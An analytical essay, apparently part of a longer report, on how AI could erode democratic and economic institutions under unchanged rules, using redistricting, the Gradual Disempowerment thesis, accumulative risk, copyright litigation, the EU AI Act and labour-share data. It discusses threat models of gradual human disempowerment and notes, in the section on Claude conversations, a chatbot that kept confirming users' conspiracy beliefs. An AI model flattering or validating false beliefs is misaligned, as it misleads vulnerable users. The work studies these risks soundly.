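*Baker v. Carr* allowed federal courts to hear complaints about unequal districts, and further rulings soon required states to redraw them. According to *Elbridge Gerry's Salamander*, these decisions changed what would happen if a state failed to pass a new congressional map. Politicians now had to consider that a court might step in. Redistricting, which had been rare and hard to predict, became regular and unavoidable.

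This overcame neglect, but it gave power to whoever controlled the fallback. Before the 1960s, Democrats outside the South could expect only 44.6% of seats in the House of Representatives if they won half the vote. This bias disappeared in the mid-1960s. The book attributes the change largely to the mostly Democratic courts that supervised the new maps, at a time when Republicans had also lost ground in state governments. A compulsory schedule also does not prevent politicians from redrawing districts too often. Cox (2004), in *Partisan Fairness and Redistricting Politics*, pointed out that most states could redraw their districts as often as they liked, so the ten-year cycle set only a minimum.

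Britain has tried scheduled reviews of constituency boundaries both with and without automatic effect. In the version without it, independent commissions reviewed the boundaries, but Parliament had to approve the result. According to the House of Commons Library, a review due in 2013 was abandoned and the deadline was moved to 2018. The commissions met the new deadline, but ministers never put the new boundaries before Parliament, although they were required to do so "as soon as may be". In March 2020 the government announced it would drop the plan, which would have cut the number of seats from 650 to 600. England's constituencies were still based on where voters had lived in February 2000.

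A law passed that December removed Parliament's vote on the boundaries. The commissions finished their next review in June 2023, and the new map came into force on 29 November (Boundary Commission, *Parliamentary Constituencies Order 2023*, 2023). It took effect automatically for the 2024 election, according to SPICe Spotlight's *UK General Election 2024* (2024). Labour had objected to Parliament losing its final say, although Parliament can still stop a review by passing a new law.

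The 2020 law also replaced "as soon as may be" with a four-month limit, except in exceptional circumstances. According to the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary Constituencies Act 2020 Explanatory Notes* (2020), a minister who misses the limit must give Parliament a written statement of the reasons within ten sitting days, and another every 20 sitting days until the new boundaries go forward.

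## How could AI weaken democracies and markets under unchanged rules?

People who lose from an outdated rule can vote, sue, strike or pay for a campaign. Part of this leverage exists only because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that can do work that once required human thought, could remove that need. They hypothesize that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or any parliament repealing a law.

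### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large social systems, such as governments and markets, serve people fairly well. They use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system gives people what they want. They do not claim that existing states are just, and they think nothing guarantees that these systems will keep serving people.

In their view, people keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting, boycotting companies and choosing between products, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A café in a rich city can sell coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay and its customers earn wages elsewhere. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and they suggest its importance is hard to see because no society has ever been without it.

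If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence shrink. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to tasks machines could not do. AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave them little other work to move to. Firms and governments that insisted on human control would then be slower and more expensive than their rivals, so even reluctant managers would face pressure to give it up.

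Some systems already reward harmful conduct, and AI could make that conduct more effective. For example, a company that profits from compulsive viewing could use AI to find out what keeps each viewer watching. Because the economy, culture and the state influence one another, a failure in one can spread to the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

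The argument gets less certain as it goes on. Hardly anyone would dispute that governments and markets now depend on human work, but the claim that AI will replace most of this work is a forecast. The conclusion also requires that no other safeguard replaces this dependence, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

### A translation into drift

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "drift" loosely, for any movement away from what people want, and do not draw on Hacker, Mahoney or Thelen. To read their argument as a case of drift in the narrower sense is therefore an interpretation. On this reading, the circumstances in which an electoral law operates include how much the government needs its voters' cooperation. If AI reduces that need while the law and the counting of votes stay the same, the change has the form of drift:

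f(R, A, C) → f(R, A, C′)

Japan's outdated allocation of seats only made some votes count for more than others. With AI, votes would still count equally, but all of them would lose influence to whoever controls the AI systems.

The translation has two weaknesses. First, a government's need for its citizens is part of an explanation of why elections work, and nobody can look it up as they can a price index. It is therefore unclear how much of a vote's effect comes from the vote itself and how much from the government's dependence on its citizens. Second, it is unclear what would count as updating the rule. Congress can restore the value of the minimum wage by raising it, but no electoral law can make a government need its citizens again. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues discuss, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own, would protect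 people's influence by other means.

### Taxes, officials and soldiers

Most governments depend on taxes that come largely from people's work, which gives them a reason to educate people and let them prosper. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their people partly because they relied on them for money and military service. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, most of the government's revenue would come from the profits those systems generated. The government could then neglect schools without losing much income.

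Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which depend on income from oil or similar sources. Such governments tax little, so citizens have less reason to make demands, and the money helps keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on the use of AI, draws the same comparison, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services. These countries are better evidence that a government can provide for people without answering to them.

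Even that is not inevitable. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. However, Norway also taxes wages and needs workers, so its example does not show what would happen in a country that needed neither workers nor taxes on their wages.

Governments also need people to carry out their orders. An official can use judgment in applying a harsh rule, and a court or a parliamentary committee can question her about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that has replaced many officials with AI and has less petty corruption and more efficient services. Politicians still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means. An oversight board can review a decision only with the help of more AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar scenario in which elections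 continue and representatives ratify what the systems recommend, but the real choices happen earlier, when the systems generate the recommendations.

People could lose influence in this way without losing their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from what people care about even while employment figures look normal.

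A government's dependence on soldiers and police restrains it most directly. If it treats them or their communities too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints, and might let a government stop protests before they grew. Military law in many countries requires soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders. Even if parliament did not change that rule and courts did not reinterpret it, it would not protect people from a unit without soldiers.

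### Wages, labour law and competition law

Firms produce what people with money will buy, and most people get their money from work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect that households would lose much of their power to steer production if AI replaced their labour, even under the same laws of property and contract. This could happen while workers became richer, as some invented figures show:

| | Before | After |
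|---|---|---|
| **Total output** | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Wages** | 60 | 80 |
| **Wages as a share of output** | 60% | 8% |

Workers can buy a third more than before, but firms now have far more reason to serve other customers, such as companies that build data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI firms bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

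The figures count only wages as income. If the same households owned shares in the AI firms, or received payments from a tax on those firms, their purchasing power might keep up with output. Demand therefore depends on ownership and redistribution as well as on automation, and a legislature can change both ownership and redistribution.

Labour law protects workers by placing duties on their employers, including minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Suppose an employer has to pay a worker at least $15 an hour plus $3 in contributions, and an AI system can do the same task for $10. The law still guarantees $15 to anyone who has the job, but the employer no longer offers the job. Repealing the law would hardly help, because the worker could then keep the job only by costing less than $10.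 The right to strike also loses force when an employer can operate without the strikers. Both cases fit even Galvin and Hacker's narrow definition of drift.

Competition law may also be exposed to drift, although Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss it. The law generally forbids rival firms to agree on prices but allows each to watch the other's prices and set its own. That distinction made sense when managers who wanted to keep prices high usually had to talk to each other. Suppose two petrol stations let AI systems set their prices, and each system learns that the other will match any cut within seconds. Both may settle on a high price without the firms communicating. Drivers would then pay as much as they would to a cartel, but a court may find no agreement to punish. Judges could preserve the law's effect by reading "agreement" more broadly.

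### The steps that somebody decides

Much of the scenario results from decisions rather than drift. For example, a ministry begins to use AI for benefit claims because somebody signs a contract. If the legislature has passed a law to authorise the system alongside the existing procedure, this is layering. If officials rely on discretion they already have, the change comes closest to conversion, although the ministry may have no new purpose beyond saving money. In either case, the decision is recorded in a contract, an order or a budget entry.

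*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses the "A-corp", a new kind of legal entity for AI agents that could be a case of layering in markets. It considers the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment by putting much of the economy under AI control. It replies that AI will become more important to the economy anyway, and that control by A-corps may be no worse than AI control without them. If a legislature created A-corps by statute, critics could at least oppose the bill.

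The main steps in these scenarios can be classified as follows:

| Step | Type of change | Who decides? | Likely record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax revenue moves from wages to AI profits** | Drift in what elections achieve | Nobody decides on the overall shift | Tax statistics |
| **Employers replace workers with AI** | Drift in labour law | Each employer, about its own staff | Company accounts and redundancy notices |
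| **Officials hand decisions to AI under an existing statute** | Closest to conversion | A minister or head of agency | Contracts, guidance and budgets |
| **Lawmakers authorise AI decisions or AI companies** | Layering | The legislature | Bills and votes |
| **An army replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons** | Layering or conversion in the army, and drift in rules that rely on soldiers' consent | The government and its commanders | Orders and procurement budgets |

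As the last row shows, one purchase can be a decision about one institution and a change of circumstances for another. A defence minister who buys autonomous weapons is deciding how the army will fight. She may not be thinking about the constitution, which works partly because soldiers can refuse to act against it. Hacker faced a similar difficulty with workplace health insurance, where the label for a change depended on whether employers counted as part of the institution.

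AI could transform a state through thousands of identifiable decisions, none of which determined the combined result. Opponents could contest each purchase when it happened, but they would have to argue that one more contract for useful software contributed to a distant and uncertain harm.

### Accumulated damage and a trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity could not recover. In her decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes this abruptly. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms weaken society over the years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

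Her illustrative scenario takes place in 2040. Fabricated recordings have made public debate nearly impossible, democracies have adopted mass surveillance, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who have learned to distrust what they hear resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A less weakened society might have recovered from the blackouts.

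Kasirzadeh argues that institutions help a society repair itself, but that this capacity declines as harms accumulate, so each new disruption is more likely to make the others worse. Only part of this process resembles drift. Governments decide to set up surveillance programmes, for example, although nobody decides that citizens should stop trusting the authorities. If governments use up the trust they depend on, "exhaustion" describes the process better than "drift".

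Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is true, though the same connections also helped to spread the vaccines. The second is that the model is too complex to be useful. She replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should develop early warning signs. But she leaves finding the critical thresholds to later work, so no one can yet use the hypothesis to judge how close a society is to one.

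The two gradual accounts would look different to someone living through them. In hers, a crisis eventually makes the damage obvious. In the milder scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, the economy grows, elections take place on time, and a crisis may never occur. This makes their hypothesis harder to test, because a long period of calm would be consistent with it.

### Law, universities and the press

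In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) make the stronger claim that existing AI erodes the rule of law, higher education and journalism when people use it "according to its design", without misuse or malfunction. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine, which are close to what historical institutionalists call informal rules.

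They think AI damages expertise, decision-making and relationships between people. Staff who hand their tasks to AI lose practice and have less to pass on to newcomers. Automating decisions removes chances for somebody to object. People who consult a chatbot instead of a colleague encounter less disagreement, which an organisation needs to adapt.

In an example from law, they imagine a taxpayer who is told she owes $100,000 because the tax authority's new AI system has found unpaid taxes. Nobody at the authority knows exactly how the system reached the figure. The tax code has not changed, but she can hardly contest a decision if no one can give her the reasons for it. In universities, students who let AI do their work don't learn what the work was meant to teach. Newspapers have to compete with large amounts of cheap AI-generated text, which makes readers less likely to trust any of it.

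The loss of expertise resembles exhaustion, since an organisation's normal work wears out something it needs. Hartzog and Silbey credit the legal scholar Ari Waldman with the suggestion that AI may move human judgment from the doctor or official to the system's designers rather than replace it, which points to conversion instead. If he is right, identifiable people still make the decisions at identifiable times, but the people affected are much less likely to find out about those decisions.

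Some of the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Hartzog and Silbey call DOGE, the Trump administration's "Department of Government Efficiency", a textbook example of how AI rots institutions. But political leaders created DOGE to make drastic changes to the civil service, so it does not show that AI erodes an institution whose leaders want to preserve it. Other examples concern errors, such as a system at the US drug regulator that reportedly invented studies, and such errors will matter less as AI becomes more accurate. The arguments about lost practice and missing reasons do not depend on errors, and may even be stronger for a system that is nearly always right, because people would have less reason to keep checking it.

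Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 that AI seems to be compared with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to be. Real ones have serious faults, he argues, and AI might reduce some of them. Both points are in his abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces. In Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, the legal scholar Paul Horwitz assesses both papers and quotes one of Perlman's examples, that for many people who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help at all.

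Perlman has found that the effect of AI, like the size of drift, depends on the baseline. AI advice is a decline compared with a court in which everyone has a good lawyer, but it could be an improvement in a court where many people have to represent themselves. This does not refute the claim that AI makes institutions worse, because a faulty institution can still deteriorate, but anyone who makes the claim has to measure how well the institution worked before.

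Horwitz considers the objection somewhat beside the point. He values the original article for its attention to the norms and hierarchies that hold institutions together, but he thinks commitment to these was already fading and that AI is speeding up the decline. If he is right, a simple comparison of an institution before and after it adopted AI would overstate AI's effect, because some of the decline would have happened anyway.

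### Resistance and legislation

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both treat the public as passive. He argues that feedback in their scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas people who lose out from a new technology often fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and rural protesters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than those who lost their jobs to earlier machines.

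People also act on what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause it to fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A forecast of disempowerment could instead help prevent disempowerment if it alarmed people enough to act. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect its development.

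He also expects events to take several diverging paths, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Communist Party tightly controls AI deployment in China, and the United States leaves more to companies. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, write of a loss of influence that would be global and permanent.

The criticism is right that neither account says much about who would organise against AI or under what conditions they would win, but it goes too far in claiming that both leave out correction. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag, in which society sometimes recovers while its fragility grows overall. Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length the checks between the economy, culture and the state, and argue that these could fail.

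Resistance can also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that an uprising the government suppresses can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

It is unclear whether voters would notice what was happening in time to elect people to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Voters in such an economy would have little to complain about in the years when they could most easily get a law passed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that governments tend to focus on visible emergencies. In the paper's account, they repeatedly rescue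 industries close to collapse, while nobody deals with the decline in people's wider economic role.

*Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Lawmakers could also use indexation, so that payments to households rise automatically as the share of income from work falls.

### Whether correction would still work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state would not necessarily keep one another in check, because influence between these systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their wealth to shape both laws and public attitudes.

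Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. If AI displaces workers and the state supports them, the government no longer needs their taxes and can put pressure on them because they depend on its support. If the state protects people from AI-generated propaganda, it gains power over what they read. Meanwhile, companies, governments and individuals have their own reasons to adopt more AI.

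*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the decline begins in culture. People form their values through culture and use those values to govern the economy and the state, so a distorted culture would lead to poor politics and weak regulation of AI. The paper claims that this has already happened with social media algorithms, which it says have radicalised debate and shifted elections. The only work it cites for these effects dates from 2014, which is too early to have measured most of them.

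The tobacco example supports both sides. Governments eventually restricted cigarette advertising and raised cigarette taxes, and smoking fell in many countries. Tobacco companies delayed this correction, and many people died as a result, but the companies did not prevent it. The reply by Kulveit and colleagues therefore shows only that correction could fail.

Their most persuasive point is that AI would affect every system at once. Federal courts could correct Tennessee's electoral map because their own power did not depend on it. If courts, newspapers and neighbouring governments were all adopting AI for similar reasons, there might be no outside institution left to correct the others. The divergence that Jedlička expects would help, since a country that had preserved more human influence could serve as a model for others. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that such countries would fall behind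 those that restricted AI less.

In the cases that Galvin and Hacker studied, people fought drift with money, allies and access to other parts of government. AI would not affect all such resources equally:

| Source of leverage | What it depends on | If AI did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Strikes** | Employers' need for workers | Mostly gone |
| **Money for campaigns** | Wages, union dues and donations | Much smaller, unless people had other income |
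| **Business allies** | Firms that suffer when people do | Fewer, though some firms would still sell to households |
| **Lawsuits** | Judges who can rule against the government and officials who obey | Intact in law, but less certain in practice |
| **Votes** | Officials who accept the result and can act on it | Intact in law, but less certain in practice |

A toy calculation shows why this matters. Let a be the share of work that AI does. Suppose that people's grievances grow in proportion to a, and that their leverage equals the share of work that still needs them, 1 − a. If the pressure for correction is the product of the two, then

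pressure = a × (1 − a)

The pressure is 0.09 when AI does 10% of the work, peaks at 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. At first people have little reason to use their leverage, and by the time they have good reason, they have little leverage left. If passing a law takes a pressure of 0.2, they can succeed only while AI does between about 28% and 72% of the work.

Now suppose that half of their leverage comes from votes and courts and does not depend on work. The formula becomes

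pressure = a × (1 − a/2)

This keeps rising until AI does all the work, so the opportunity never ends. The numbers are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that the outcome depends mainly on how much influence people would keep if nobody needed their labour.

American history gives mixed evidence on whether people without jobs can protect their interests by voting. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet they obtained indexed benefits. Poor mothers without jobs also had the vote, but they could not stop the 1996 welfare law. Neither group closely resembles a majority without work, because both lived in a country that still needed most people's work. Such a majority would have far more votes than those mothers did, but unlike pensioners, it could not rely on the support of working voters.

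People harmed by AI would therefore probably lose the power to strike and much of the money that paid for earlier campaigns. Elections and courts could still help them unless officials ignored a result or a ruling, or came to rely so heavily on AI advice that a change of government made little difference. Such reliance could develop gradually. Open defiance would require a decision, and it is risky for a government whose soldiers might refuse to support it.

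*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence from losing it permanently, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain it. People who had lost their bargaining power at work could still regain influence if they could vote out the government and the armed forces would accept the result. Automating armies and police, even though it takes explicit government orders, therefore endangers people's ability to regain influence more than automating ordinary work does.

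## What evidence is there of AI changing institutions this way?

The argument for gradual disempowerment mostly concerns an economy in which AI does most of the work, and no such economy exists. If the argument is sound, weaker versions of the same effects should already appear where people use AI under rules that predate it. Some writers assume they do. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, write that AI "increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies, and electoral systems", but they do not measure how often this happens or what results. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, count slow, large-scale erosion among the risks that AI poses to a whole society, and explore these risks mainly through two hypothetical scenarios, about a power grid and a welfare system.

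Observed cases are harder to find, and most of them turn out to involve something other than drift.

### Emergency payments in Peru

Gualdi and Ong (2025), in *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, apply the concepts of drift and conversion to SISFOH, which they call an AI system. Peru's government uses it to decide which households are poor enough for welfare. SISFOH sorts households into "not poor", "poor" and "very poor" by criteria such as salary, electricity consumption and whether they have a vehicle or private health insurance. Over the years, more and more ministries and agencies came to rely on its classifications.

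When COVID-19 reached Peru, the government imposed a lockdown and announced a single payment of 380 soles, about $110, for each eligible household. Officials used SISFOH to draw up the list, giving priority to poor and very poor urban households and excluding those with a member in a public-sector job. They designed and delivered the payment in less than two weeks, but misallocations affected nearly 10% of recipients. Some households received money they were not entitled to, and others in need received nothing.

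SISFOH's categories reflected life before the pandemic. A street trader listed as "not poor" could lose her whole income in a week and still be listed that way. The government therefore added further payments, including some for self-employed workers and rural households. To reach informal workers, according to a former minister, officials took the national identity register, removed everyone who still had a formal job and paid the rest. Gualdi and Ong call this "reverse targeting". The government kept widening the payments until coverage was almost universal.

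Gualdi and Ong interpret the first payment as drift, because officials applied the old categories after circumstances had changed. They think SISFOH made this more likely, because staff were used to it and changing the categories would have meant rebuilding software at the centre of the welfare system. They interpret the later payments as conversion, because officials took data meant to exclude people who were not poor and used it to include some of them.

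The first interpretation is plausible but hard to confirm. Gualdi and Ong give no error rate from before the pandemic, so the 10% does not show that SISFOH had become less accurate. Some of the errors may have come from old or missing records. The evidence on why officials kept the system comes from six late-2022 interviews with three former ministers, a former deputy minister and two senior civil servants. They knew how the government had made its decisions, but they had made many of them themselves, which gave them a reason to describe the system as indispensable.

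The later payments look more like layering than conversion, because the government introduced new payments with new conditions and left SISFOH's categories unchanged. The identity register in the former minister's example is a separate database. But the former deputy minister said that officials also used SISFOH data to identify people who were not poor, and that use fits conversion well.

SISFOH is also a doubtful example of AI. Gualdi and Ong refer to its "AI algorithm", but they describe a combination of criteria, variables and filters that a clerk could apply with a paper form, and they don't mention any model that learns from data. Darius and colleagues treat systems that reason from explicit rules as one branch of AI, so the label is defensible. But Kulveit and colleagues are worried about systems that can replace human judgment. Habit and the cost of changing shared software would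 make officials slow to abandon any large government database, whether or not it contained AI.

However SISFOH is classified, ministers corrected the policy through explicit decisions during the emergency. If the first payment was a case of drift, the drift ended when they authorised the next payments. They had an advantage over people facing slower change, because a lockdown makes new poverty obvious within weeks.

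### Copyright and AI training

A longer-running case is the US market for books, news and other writing. American copyright law lets people copy a work without permission if the copying is "fair use". Congress wrote this rule into the Copyright Act in 1976 and last amended it in 1992. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the work's market.

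Companies train AI systems on enormous numbers of works, often whole ones, and the resulting systems can produce text that competes with the originals. The clause therefore decides far more than it used to, although its wording has not changed. Authors, news outlets, music labels and others have filed dozens of lawsuits over this, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Three cases produced the first rulings:

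| Case | First ruling on fair use | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thomson Reuters v. Ross** | 11 February 2025 | Not fair use | An appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026 |
| **Bartz v. Anthropic** | 23 June 2025 | Training was fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not | The parties settled for $1.5 billion |
| **Kadrey v. Meta** | 25 June 2025 | Fair use, because of gaps in the authors' case | Other claims remained for trial |

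Ross Intelligence, a small company, built a search engine for lawyers and trained it on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw database. In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely declined to decide the case without a trial because the parties disputed the facts, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. He changed his mind in 2025, when he found infringement of 2,243 headnotes and rejected the defence of fair use, the ABA Journal reported.

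The decision on Ross's appeal was the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross had copied a rival's material to build a competing product and lost, which fits that description. In this case the clause still protected the copyright owner, so its effect did not drift.

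Ross's search engine was not generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, and it is uncertain how far the ruling will apply to companies that make such systems. Madigan (2026) states his view in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice.

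The two California cases did involve generative AI, and they give the best evidence on what type of change this is. The same federal district court decided both, two days apart. In Bartz, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use. Meta also won in Kadrey, but Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises that judge's view as being that such training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of poor lawyering by the other side. The text of the clause (R) and the state of the technology (C) were practically identical in the two cases, so the disagreement came from how the judges applied the clause (A).

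This is better described as conversion than drift, at least since 2025, and it resembles the courts' treatment of the Sherman Act. Drift fits the earlier years, when companies were already training AI on copyrighted work and no court had ruled on whether that was legal.

AI companies could object that judges who side with them are not giving the clause a new purpose. They cite earlier decisions, including one from 2015 that let Google scan whole books to make them searchable. If training is fair use for the same reasons, the courts' reading has stayed the same and technology has changed what it permits, which is drift. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told a New York court that the older cases are different, and that a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a portrait by Andy Warhol has undermined them. In effect, the lawyers are arguing about whether the change is drift or conversion. The Warhol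 decision also shows that judges were revising their approach to fair use for reasons unrelated to AI.

The New York court is hearing a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, calls these suits the most important opportunity yet to resolve whether training is fair use, and argues that it is. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) reported that the last written arguments were due on 6 November 2026, with no date for a hearing. As of the day before that deadline, American courts had still not settled the question, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

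Every ruling so far has been a decision by a named judge on a known date. But some of the most important decisions came earlier and in private, when companies chose to train on copyrighted work before any court had ruled. Litigation can also change a market before there is a ruling. Ross shut down its search engine in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, four years before Judge Bibas decided against it. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay is little evidence of the price of training data, because the judge had already held that the training itself was lawful and only the pirated library remained in dispute.

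### New rules in the European Union

European Union legislators responded to AI by making new rules, which is a clear example of layering by open decision. The European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, the member states' governments approved it in May, and it entered into force that August.

The EU's AI Act adds to older law without replacing it. The EU already regulated the safety of products such as toys and lifts, and a manufacturer that builds AI into the safety functions of such a product must also meet the Act's requirements. The EU's data-protection law also remains in force, but the Act affects how it works in places. For example, the Act lets developers process some sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in certain systems, subject to safeguards.

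Other parts of the Act cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

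The AI Act could itself drift, and its drafters seem to have thought about this. Inflation will erode the maximum fine of €15 million, but for companies with a turnover above €500 million the maximum is 3% of turnover, which grows with the company. The Act also presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, though somebody there still has to notice the problem and act on it.

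The EU's AI Act is evidence against the idea that legislatures will simply neglect AI, but it does not show that they can keep up with it. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models are four months old. If officials rarely use those powers, the effects will not appear in a count of new rules.

### Pay and the use of AI by American firms

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy as income moves from workers to the owners of AI. Such a shift could show up in labour's share of national income. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that this put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

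Most of the decline came before the present AI boom. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual figures, the share peaked at a little over 58% in 1970 and had fallen to about 52% by 2013, nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Roughly six of the nine percentage points were therefore lost before AI could have had much effect. Economists have blamed foreign competition and weaker unions, among other causes, and these continued after chatbots arrived. Measuring from the peak also exaggerates the decline, as it does with the minimum wage.

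Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at about 60%, but that figure comes from a different measure. Broader measures usually count part of self-employed people's earnings as pay, while the 49.6% covers only employees, so the gap between the two figures is not a fall in labour's share.

AI may have contributed to the fall in compensation's share of national income since 2013, which is about 2.4 points. But only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. If the firms that use AI pay a quarter of all compensation, or about 13 points of national income, their payrolls would have had to shrink by about 18% relative to national income to explain the whole fall. A cut of that size should be easy to see in their accounts. The cut could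 be smaller if large employers use AI more than others, because the firms that use AI would then pay more than a quarter of all compensation.

AI can also lower labour's share of gross domestic income without anyone losing pay, because that total includes companies' profits and an allowance for the wear of their equipment. When a company fills a data centre with expensive chips that will be outdated in a few years, both the chip maker's profits and the allowance can rise. Wages then become a smaller part of a larger total. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, but a few years of heavy construction do not amount to a lasting loss of bargaining power.

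A fall in the labour share causes drift only where a rule depends on that share, as a payroll tax does. Suppose a country taxes employees' compensation at 10%. If compensation falls from 58% to 50% of national income, revenue from the tax falls from 5.8% to 5% of national income, a drop of about a seventh, although nobody has changed the law. Rules of this kind have probably been drifting in the United States for decades. The figures do not show how much of the recent drift is due to AI.

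### Conversations with a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper from January 2026, has the largest set of data on people giving up judgment to AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

The ratings covered the risk that a conversation would lead someone to false beliefs, replace her moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. In one group of conversations, the chatbot kept confirming users' claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In another, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the answers word for word.

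| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| **Severe risk of distorted beliefs** | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| **Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs** | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| **Signs that a user had acted against her own values** | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| **Moderate or severe risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle** | About 8% |
| **Moderate or severe risk in conversations about software** | Below 1% |

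The rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. The severity ratings are also rough. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. If all four were equally common, random guesses would be that close 62.5% of the time.

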